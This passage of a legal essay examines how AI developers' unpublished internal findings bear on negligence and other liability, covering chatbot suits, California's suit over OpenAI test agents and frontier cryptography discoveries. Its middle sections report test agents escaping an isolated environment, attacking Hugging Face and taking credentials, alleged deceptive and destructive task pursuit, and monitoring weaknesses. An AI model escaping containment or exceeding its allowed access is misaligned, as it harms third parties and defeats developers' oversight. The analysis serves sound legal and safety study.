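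The 30 suits filed in September also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation, and that Altman ratified the decision. Bond reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. If the investigators had found a credible threat, the company knew of it, and a court deciding ordinary negligence would ask whether keeping quiet was reasonable, whoever made the decision. The dispute matters more for punitive damages, which in California depend on what senior people did or approved.

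OpenAI's strongest defense may be that it owed the victims no duty. In general, people have no duty to control a stranger or warn others about one. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, but the exception rests on the relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company might argue that it has no such relationship with its users. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The second argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge if OpenAI's investigators did report a credible threat.

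A duty to report could also lead the police to investigate many people who pose no threat, because most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose software flags 10,000 users a year and five of them are planning an attack. Reporting all 10,000 would send the police after 9,995 people who are not planning one. But if trained reviewers narrow the list to 40 accounts that include four of the five, reporting those 40 would be a mistake in 36 cases and a chance to prevent an attack in four. A report is therefore much easier to justify when it rests on an assessment by specialists than when it rests on an automated flag. OpenAI said in April that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The plaintiffs will have to show that this threshold was too high or that the shooter's messages met it.

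They also claim that banning the account was an inadequate precaution because she opened a second one. OpenAI says it did not learn of the second account until after the shooting. Newsday reports that the Gebala suit seeks a court order requiring the company to keep out users it has banned for violent misuse. A report to the police would have come eight months before the attack, so the plaintiffs must show that the RCMP would probably have acted on it and prevented the attack. Altman has apologized for not alerting law enforcement, but his apology does not settle whether the law required OpenAI to do so or whether a report would have saved anyone.

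OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the shooter's chat logs made public by December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's replies to a self-identified minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases," according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should show how specific the threats were, but not how OpenAI's investigators interpreted them.

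In April a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to harass her. Her lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say that OpenAI's safety system had previously flagged him. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that a California judge, Harold Kahn, ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6. The order was an emergency measure, and Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

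## California's suit over OpenAI's test agents

The chatbot suits concern products that companies had already released. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over experimental models that the company was still testing. The models powered agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, and those agents had attacked another company. The state does not claim negligence, but much of its case is about what OpenAI knew before the attack.

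### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but hundreds of agents reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

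The known damage was limited. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software. OpenAI said the agents were looking for answers to the test it had set them. It also said the model was an internal prototype that was never meant for release and had since been deactivated.

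In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California announced a formal investigation the same month. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

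### What California alleges OpenAI knew

Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI was well aware that the models behave unpredictably and can act destructively and deceptively to complete a task. He makes all his factual allegations on information and belief, as Garcia did with some of her allegations about Google.

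OpenAI says it heard about the attack from Hugging Face, but that does not answer this allegation, because a company can know that its models are dangerous without knowing that they are attacking someone. What OpenAI knew about the general danger matters to whether it should have run the tests as it did, while its knowledge of the attack matters to whether it should have stopped the agents sooner.

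Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI had actual knowledge if an employee responsible for the tests saw those signs and ignored them, but the state can prove only constructive knowledge if everyone missed them. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

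His most specific allegation is that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An admission by the company is better evidence than an outsider's inference, but the total does not show how many of the incidents OpenAI knew about before July. An escape that happened in June but was discovered in September could not have informed a decision made in July. The incidents may also vary widely in seriousness, from an agent that briefly exceeded its instructions to one that broke into another company's servers.

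Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cites OpenAI's October account of weaknesses in its monitoring and its later research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures would help prove what OpenAI knew in July only if its staff had made the findings by then.

### OpenAI's response

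OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office.

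The point about other laboratories has some force. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and similar groups told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI did the same, a court could treat that as some evidence of reasonable care. But Swanwick's rule in *Stokes* protects a common practice that employers have followed "without mishap," and a developer whose own records showed repeated escapes could not claim its testing met that description.

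The new safeguards are not an admission of fault. California law does not let plaintiffs use precautions taken after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to take them.

Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, the state has seen little of OpenAI's internal record, so discovery will be especially important.

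### What knowledge adds to the state's claims

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. The state can win by showing that these statements were likely to mislead people. Unlike ordinary fraud, the claim does not require proof that OpenAI knew the statements were false or meant to deceive anyone.

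Knowledge matters more to the penalty, because a judge must consider how willful the misconduct was. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total could depend far more on how the judge counts violations than on the number of incidents. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If each of a million misled customers counted instead, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

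The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a highway. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and he wants the court to order the company to change its practices. Knowledge can be central to such a claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former lead-paint manufacturers liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. But carelessness may be enough where a defendant's own activity creates the danger, so constructive knowledge could suffice.

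A court weighing an order about future testing can also consider what OpenAI has learned since July. The later reports and newly discovered incidents are therefore more useful to Bonta than to a plaintiff trying to prove that OpenAI was negligent in July. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, by contrast, asks for a judgment that OpenAI breached its duty of care, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

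### The nonprofits' suit and the companies' public warnings

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, but they want much more than Bonta does. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

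The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. They need this allegation because a private plaintiff under the statute must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI told his office, whereas the nonprofits rely heavily on executives' public statements. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes very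 badly. They also cite Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements would make it hard for the defendants to argue that nobody could have foreseen serious harm. However, they are weak evidence of superior knowledge because anyone can read them. Most are also predictions or opinions, and companies list risks in stock-market filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. Even an estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster does not identify a faulty test environment or show what would have fixed it.

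Bonta says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These warnings are more useful because they concern the kind of harm that happened, but they show only that OpenAI knew such attacks were possible, not how likely its own agents were to carry one out. They are also a weak defense, because Hugging Face could not have worked out when to expect an attack or how to stop it from a general statement that AI can be used for hacking.

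### Incident logs in a negligence claim

Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face for most of its likely losses. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, and a private plaintiff can generally recover only money that the defendant obtained from that plaintiff. Any money Hugging Face spent on investigators and on replacing its credentials did not go to OpenAI. Hugging Face would need another claim, such as negligence, to recover it.

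OpenAI's records of earlier incidents would be its best evidence of breach. Unlike Pretty Polly's table in *Baker*, which came from a published standard, they would be fresh knowledge even on Lord Mance's strict view, because no outsider could have compiled them. They could also support an estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer's logs show 20 escapes in 200,000 test runs, or 1 in 10,000. If it plans another 5,000 runs under the same conditions, and each run carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one escape is

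1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39 percent

A risk that looks negligible for one run is therefore substantial over the whole series. The developer would also need to estimate how often an escape harms someone, and the logs should help with that too.

The logs would not prove that OpenAI should have stopped testing. Bonta objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments, but a developer may need to do so to find out what a model can do, and the public benefits if the developer discovers a danger before release. Hugging Face would have a stronger argument that OpenAI should have contained and watched the agents better, because doing so would have reduced the danger while keeping the benefits of testing.

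### Why breaking an internal policy does not prove breach

A written policy can help prove what a developer knew. If a developer requires staff to monitor test agents continuously, its managers probably recognized that unwatched agents could cause harm and thought monitoring was feasible. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what due care required.

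But the jury decides what reasonable care requires, and a company may choose to do more. If a policy calls for checks every hour but a reasonable developer would check every four hours, an employee who waits two hours has broken the policy without being negligent. If the law treated every such lapse as a breach of duty, a company could reduce its liability by writing weaker rules or none at all. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that an opera house was not liable merely for failing to follow internal guidelines that went beyond reasonable care.

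A plaintiff therefore has to show why the rule mattered. If engineers wrote it after an earlier escape and warned that agents would get out again without it, ignoring the rule would be strong evidence of negligence, while ignoring a rule about paperwork would not. Following the policy does not prove reasonable care either, since the policy may be too weak.

The broken policies may help Bonta more than they would help Hugging Face. If OpenAI told the public that it followed certain safeguards but did not, its statements were misleading whether or not reasonable care required those safeguards.

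### Whether OpenAI owed a duty for economic loss

Even with good evidence of breach, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. People ordinarily owe such a duty when their conduct creates a risk of physical injury or property damage. Courts are much more reluctant to recognize a duty to prevent purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without such injury or damage. If agents disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died, the patient's family would not face this obstacle, but a company that had only spent money responding to an intrusion probably would.

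California's leading recent authority on purely economic loss is the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A months-long leak from an underground storage site drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The state's Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to protect those businesses from purely economic loss, even though the loss was foreseeable. This was partly because the court saw no sensible way to limit which businesses could recover. OpenAI's logs might make an attack more foreseeable, but they would not help a court set that limit.

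Hugging Face could argue that the intrusion damaged its property, but *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) makes that argument harder. A former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court held that he had not wrongfully interfered with Intel's computers because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired their functioning. *Hamidi* concerned a different tort, but a court might similarly regard copied data and replaced credentials as economic loss rather than property damage. Hugging Face would have a stronger argument if the agents had destroyed files or disabled servers.

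In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that courts should expand the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Breaking into a company's servers is a clear example, since a person who did it deliberately could go to prison. The proposal would give the victim a remedy without requiring a court to decide whether software can intend anything.

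The duty would still need a limit. An attack on a hosting platform might delay thousands of developers and their customers, and compensating all of them would raise the problem that troubled the court in the gas leak case. Restricting the duty to organizations whose systems the agents entered would avoid most of that problem. It would give Hugging Face a claim but exclude a developer who lost a day's work because the site was down. No California court has adopted Ramakrishnan's proposal, so Hugging Face would be asking for a change in the law.

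### Whether product liability reaches internal deployment

Strict product liability would appeal to an injured company because it requires no proof of negligence. California has also let bystanders sue under it since 1969, so Hugging Face would not need to have bought anything from OpenAI. But strict liability applies to businesses that put products on the market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release this prototype. Agents that escape from a test are not a product the company has supplied to anyone, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General described the model as "released," according to MyChesCo.

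Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own company, among the activities that product liability may not cover. This gap is serious because a developer may use its most capable models internally before it has finished making them safe. Strict product liability also generally excludes purely economic loss, so Hugging Face would have much the same difficulty recovering damages even if a court treated the prototype as a product.

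A negligence claim does not require a sale. A chemical company can be liable for carelessly letting an experimental gas escape from its laboratory, and the same reasoning applies to a model under test. This is one reason to agree with Ramakrishnan that negligence should be the main basis for liability in AI development. He would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of breach when a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort. Under that rule, Hugging Face could get to trial without OpenAI's incident logs, though it would still want the logs to rebut any evidence that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

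## How a laboratory's unpublished findings would set its standard of care

Hugging Face's best evidence against OpenAI would be incident records that no outsider has seen. Anyone harmed by a frontier developer's model could likewise use that developer's unpublished findings as evidence. No court has decided how much care an AI developer must take once it has such a finding, but the cases on employers and manufacturers indicate what a plaintiff would have to prove.

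### What the laboratories knew first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that they also did not name any affected algorithm.

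VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been discussing this work privately since the summer. For months, a bank's security staff could have read everything published about encryption without learning what a few researchers and officials knew.

Frontier developers also learn things about their own models before anyone else can. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model, not yet broadly released, had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company would at first offer the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public could not have measured those capabilities itself.

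Sometimes a company discloses that a danger exists but not the details. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 statement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A software company that read this would have learned that its products probably had undiscovered flaws, but not where they were.

### Dangers the developer did not create

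A person who merely knows of a danger usually has no legal duty to act on it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a passerby, who has no duty to rescue a stranger. Negligence law mainly holds people liable for risks they impose on others, and a passerby who walks on leaves the stranger no worse off. A general duty to act on knowledge would also be hard to limit. If a hundred people knew about a flaw in a bank's encryption, the bank could sue all of them for keeping quiet.

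The superior-knowledge rule does not remove this obstacle, because it mostly helps a court decide whether someone who owes a duty has met that duty. The cryptographic weaknesses existed before the companies found them. If a criminal discovers one independently and robs a bank, the bank can't recover from Anthropic or OpenAI just because their researchers could have warned it.

Choi notes that a duty to act can arise from a statute, a special relationship, a contribution to the risk, or a promise to help. A laboratory would contribute to the risk if its own model helped the criminal find the weakness. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a developer owes a duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Courts often excuse a company when a third party misuses its product in an unforeseeable way, but a company would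 struggle to call a misuse unforeseeable if its own tests had revealed it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

A laboratory could also be liable if its careless security let thieves steal its findings. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about stolen models and cites a 2008 Florida decision that anyone holding anthrax must take care to keep criminals from stealing and using it. That reasoning could extend from a pathogen to information about how to break encryption.

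The companies' clearest duty concerns data they hold themselves. As the policy group Fathom points out, plaintiffs in data-breach cases often argue that a company ignored a known vulnerability. If a laboratory kept using encryption that its own researchers had found to be weak, a court would expect it to switch sooner than a company that knew only the published literature. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

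### The steps of a claim

Most plaintiffs would be suing over harm from the developer's own model, where a duty is easier to establish. They would then have to answer six questions:

1. What did the staff find?
2. Who in the company knew, and when?
3. Was this fresh knowledge, or only a stricter view of public facts?
4. How reliable was the finding?
5. What precaution did it make reasonable?
6. Would that precaution have prevented the injury?

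Suppose a company's chatbot has 50 million conversations a year about medicines. Published studies suggest that 1 conversation in 10 million leads to a serious injury, which would mean five injuries a year. The company's safety team reaches a much higher figure. Its usage records show that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves drugs that are dangerous together. In tests, the model misses the danger 1 time in 20. Doctors on the team estimate that 1 in 10 users who get such an answer will be seriously hurt. The rate is therefore

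1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200,000

or 250 injuries a year.

This finding identifies a particular failure, the people at risk and how often they get hurt, so the company can tell what to fix.

The team's knowledge counts as the company's, as the factory doctor's did in *Stokes*, because the company employs the team to look for such dangers. If the team worked for a subsidiary, the plaintiff would also have to deal with the rules on corporate groups. If an AI agent had run the tests and nobody had read its results, the plaintiff might be able to prove only constructive knowledge.

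The company must also have had the finding early enough to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said exactly when they found the cryptographic weaknesses, so a plaintiff whose claim depended on those dates would have to get them in discovery.

The medicine estimate would count as fresh knowledge even under Lord Mance's strict approach in *Baker*, because outsiders do not have the usage records. The cryptographic findings are an even clearer case. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounts a Financial Times report that the laboratories' unpublished results, not Anthropic's published papers, prompted the National Security Agency (NSA) to issue a warning that week. The findings gave the officials responsible for security guidance a reason to change their advice. A company that knew only about the attacks described in Anthropic's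 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), on a proposed digital signature scheme and a reduced version of a widely used cipher, would have no superior knowledge, because anyone could read that paper.

### What the finding is worth

Suppose the company could check the chatbot's answers against a drug database and have pharmacists review the doubtful ones. This safeguard would cost $40 million a year and prevent 80 percent of the injuries. Each injury is valued at $2 million in the table.

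| | Published rate | Internal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious injury per conversation | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Injuries a year | 5 | 250 |
| Expected harm a year | $10 million | $500 million |
| Harm the safeguard would avert | $8 million | $400 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $40 million | $40 million |

Under the Hand formula, a company can reasonably omit the safeguard if it knows only the published rate, but must pay for it if it knows the internal rate and that rate is right.

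The company can't be certain of that. Let p be the chance that the internal rate is right, and assume that otherwise the published rate is. The safeguard is worth its cost if

p × $400 million + (1 − p) × $8 million > $40 million

This is true when p is more than about 8 percent. The company could think its result was probably wrong and still have to act on it, because the losses from ignoring a real danger would be so much greater than the cost of an unnecessary safeguard. Jurors are unlikely to do this calculation, but a plaintiff's lawyer can make the same point in words.

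If the company put the chance that its internal rate was right at only 5 percent, the safeguard would avert an expected $27.6 million of harm and would not be worth buying yet, but the company might still have to investigate. Suppose a $1 million study would settle which rate was right. The study would have a 5 percent chance of confirming the internal rate and leading the company to adopt a safeguard with a net benefit of $360 million a year. It is therefore worth an expected $18 million in the first year alone, and a reasonable company would commission it.

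### How reliable the finding was

Some findings are easy to verify. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that researchers with a complete attack that runs in a few hours can send out the code and let others see whether it works. A subtle improvement to an existing attack is harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof may need human experts to confirm that the researchers stated the theorem properly.

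The doctors' figure of 1 in 10 is the least reliable of the medicine estimate's three parts, because it is a judgment, while the company can count conversations and repeat its tests. If only 1 in 100 of the misinformed users came to serious harm, there would be 25 injuries a year instead of 250, and the safeguard would prevent $40 million of harm, which equals its cost. The company's lawyers would therefore concentrate on the doctors' figure, and the plaintiff would need evidence to support it.

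A preliminary finding can also justify early action if the precaution takes a long time. According to VandeHei, the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. An organization that needs years to replace its encryption can't sensibly wait until somebody succeeds.

### Whether the precaution would have prevented the injury

A plaintiff must usually show that the injury would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care. The medicine safeguard prevents 80 percent of injuries, so, without further evidence, it would probably have protected any particular victim.

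If the precaution prevented only 30 percent, it would avert $150 million of harm for $40 million, so leaving it out would still be a breach. But each victim would have had only a 30 percent chance of being protected, so under the ordinary rule all of them could lose.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has raised a similar problem about testing. A plaintiff who proves that a developer tested its model too little must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil considers this a reason to adopt strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the causation requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In a 1962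 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages even though a search might well have failed.

AI developers may have better evidence of causation than shipowners. If a developer has kept the plaintiff's conversation, it can rerun the conversation many times with the safeguard switched on. The plaintiff's case on causation would be strong if the safeguard caught the dangerous answer in 95 of 100 reruns, and weak if it caught the answer in only five.

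### Choi and cutting-edge research

Choi expects a reasonable AI modeler to know the techniques in common use. He does not think the law would require modelers to incorporate cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice.

This is sensible as a limit on constructive knowledge. A new safety technique may work on one model and fail on another, and a developer that waits for more evidence is not necessarily careless. But the company in the medicine example learned of the danger from its own staff, without having to keep up with anyone else's research, so its actual knowledge counts however new the finding is.

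Choi's view has more force when the remedy is new. A company might know that its chatbot misses dangerous drug combinations but have only an experimental fix that could make other answers worse. It would not have to install that fix, but it would have to consider cruder measures, such as adding a warning or turning off the feature.

He also writes that the law judges professional racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers by the same standard. That is consistent with the 1974 Maryland decision about a racing driver, but not with section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)*, which lets a jury consider the professional's greater skill.

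Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree. Choi's *AI Malpractice* considers this professional standard further. According to a review on Jotwell, developers may face far greater liability if courts use the ordinary standard of reasonable care instead. But even a professional standard would not let a developer ignore its own findings, as the doctor example in *Dakter* illustrates.

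### Weil and the missing precaution

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that negligence law can do much about frontier AI. He argues that a developer is liable only if it omits a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable if it did all the standard testing and training before releasing a model and a criminal then got around the safeguards to run a huge scam. He says this is likely true even if OpenAI's engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

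In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask only whether AI companies used well-established safety practices. He compares the developer to the driver of an SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been safer.

Weil is right that knowledge alone does not make a company liable. The plaintiff must identify something the company should have done, and a judge or jury may find it easier to blame a developer for skipping a familiar test than for releasing a model at all. Swanwick wrote "may" in *Stokes*, so a defendant who knew of a danger but had no reasonable way to reduce it might not be liable.

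But his example involves a weakness everyone in the field knows about, so the engineers have no superior knowledge. If the SUV's driver had a private report that the brakes were about to fail, a court would ask whether he should have taken the trip. The requirement that a precaution be well established is also too strict. It conflicts with Swanwick's words about employers with greater knowledge, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that American courts look to reasonable practice, not merely common practice. In the medicine example, the company could not defend itself by showing that no other chatbot had pharmacists checking its answers.

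### Ramakrishnan and the decision to release

Ramakrishnan answers Weil that releasing a model can itself be a breach of duty. He relies on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company may have to give a warning, give a stronger one, or stop selling the drug. A company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also quotes Lord Reid in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside a ground. Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. But the cricket club won because the risk was very small.

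The superior-knowledge rule fits well when a company knows that its model is dangerous and that no safeguard works. The remaining precaution is not to release the model, and the burden of that precaution is the value people would have got from it. Suppose the medicine chatbot had no possible safeguard. At the published rate, its answers would have to be worth more than 20 cents per conversation to justify the expected harm, compared with more than $10 at the internal rate. The internal finding could therefore make it unreasonable to offer the feature at all.

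Plaintiffs would still struggle to win this argument. The test in *Lance* covers drugs that are too harmful for anyone, whereas a chatbot that injures 250 people may help millions. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims that a company should not have engaged in an activity, because they defer to other branches of government or because society generally accepts the risk. He doubts many would do so if a model had encouraged a child to kill himself or stolen someone's property. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended the release by saying it could do nothing about a grave danger.

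A developer can often limit a release instead of abandoning it, as OpenAI did with Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. A plaintiff has an easier case arguing that the company should have withheld one dangerous feature, or offered it to fewer people, than arguing that the model should not exist. The option to limit a release also weakens Weil's objection, because a company can restrict access even when nobody has invented a reliable safeguard.

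### Whether one laboratory's findings bind its rivals

An unpublished finding does not raise the standard of care for a company that has never heard of it. In *Baker*, what Courtaulds and Pretty Polly knew did not make Quantum liable any earlier. A rival AI developer would likewise be judged only on what it knew or ought to have known.

Sometimes one laboratory learns about a danger from another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found weaknesses in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when it simulated attempts to abuse them. Once OpenAI received those results, it had actual knowledge of them, even though a competitor had done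 the testing. The results came too late to help Adam Raine's parents prove what OpenAI knew before he died in April 2025, but someone injured later might be able to use them.

Publication gives other developers constructive knowledge of a result once they have had a reasonable time to read and assess it. It does not prove that their models have the same fault, but a rival that reads about the chatbot's mistakes with medicines has a reason to test its own chatbot. Under *Borel*, not testing would not help the rival's defense.

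A general warning has less effect. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning, like the public statements the nonprofits cite in their suit, did not reveal how dangerous any particular model was.

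The cryptographic findings are a harder case because two laboratories made them separately, so a plaintiff might argue that any competent developer with similar models should have found the weaknesses too. But both companies have exceptionally capable models and were deliberately testing what those models could do in cryptography. A smaller developer could reasonably answer that its models were less capable and that it had no reason to run such tests.

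### When the staff disagree

Staff may disagree about the facts. Suppose one researcher trusts the medicine tests and another thinks the questions were unrealistically difficult. The company then knows that the higher rate is possible and must decide how likely it is. If managers gave the higher rate a one-in-four chance of being right, the safeguard would prevent an expected $106 million of harm, so they should adopt it even if most of the staff believed the lower rate.

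They may instead agree on the facts but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. An employee who accepts the company's official estimate of a risk but finds the risk intolerable has not given the company new knowledge in Lord Mance's sense. Lord Dyson might give the objection more weight if the company itself, and not just one employee, came to share it, as he thought Courtaulds had.

Experts can also seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. On December 2, 2026, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that the cryptographic discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be right if the danger is serious but not yet imminent,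 in which case a company would have time to replace its encryption carefully but could not justify delaying the start.

How managers handle a disagreement is evidence of how careful they were. A company that repeated the tests, asked an outside expert and recorded its reasons would have a good defense even if it made the wrong choice. Those records would also help jurors deciding, years later, whether the company chose sensible tests in a field Fathom describes as very messy and new. A company that overruled its safety staff to meet a launch date would have a much weaker defense. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the suits against OpenAI make this allegation. In one, over a man who killed his mother, the plaintiff also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. As in *Raine*, the plaintiff would still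 need evidence of what further tests would have found.

### When an early result proves wrong

Courts judge care by what the defendant knew at the time, so a warning can matter even if it later proves wrong. Suppose the company ignores its internal estimate, and researchers later establish that the published rate of 1 in 10 million was right. The company may still have been in breach, because it disregarded a credible warning that justified the safeguard. A user whom the safeguard would have protected could recover damages. But with only about four such users a year, the company would owe about $8 million instead of $400 million.

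The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the safety team wrongly concludes that the chatbot is safe, the company may leave out the safeguard and 250 people a year may be hurt. The company has a good defense if the tests were thorough and it had no reason to doubt them. The defense is weaker if managers accepted a reassuring result on less evidence than they would have required for an alarming one.

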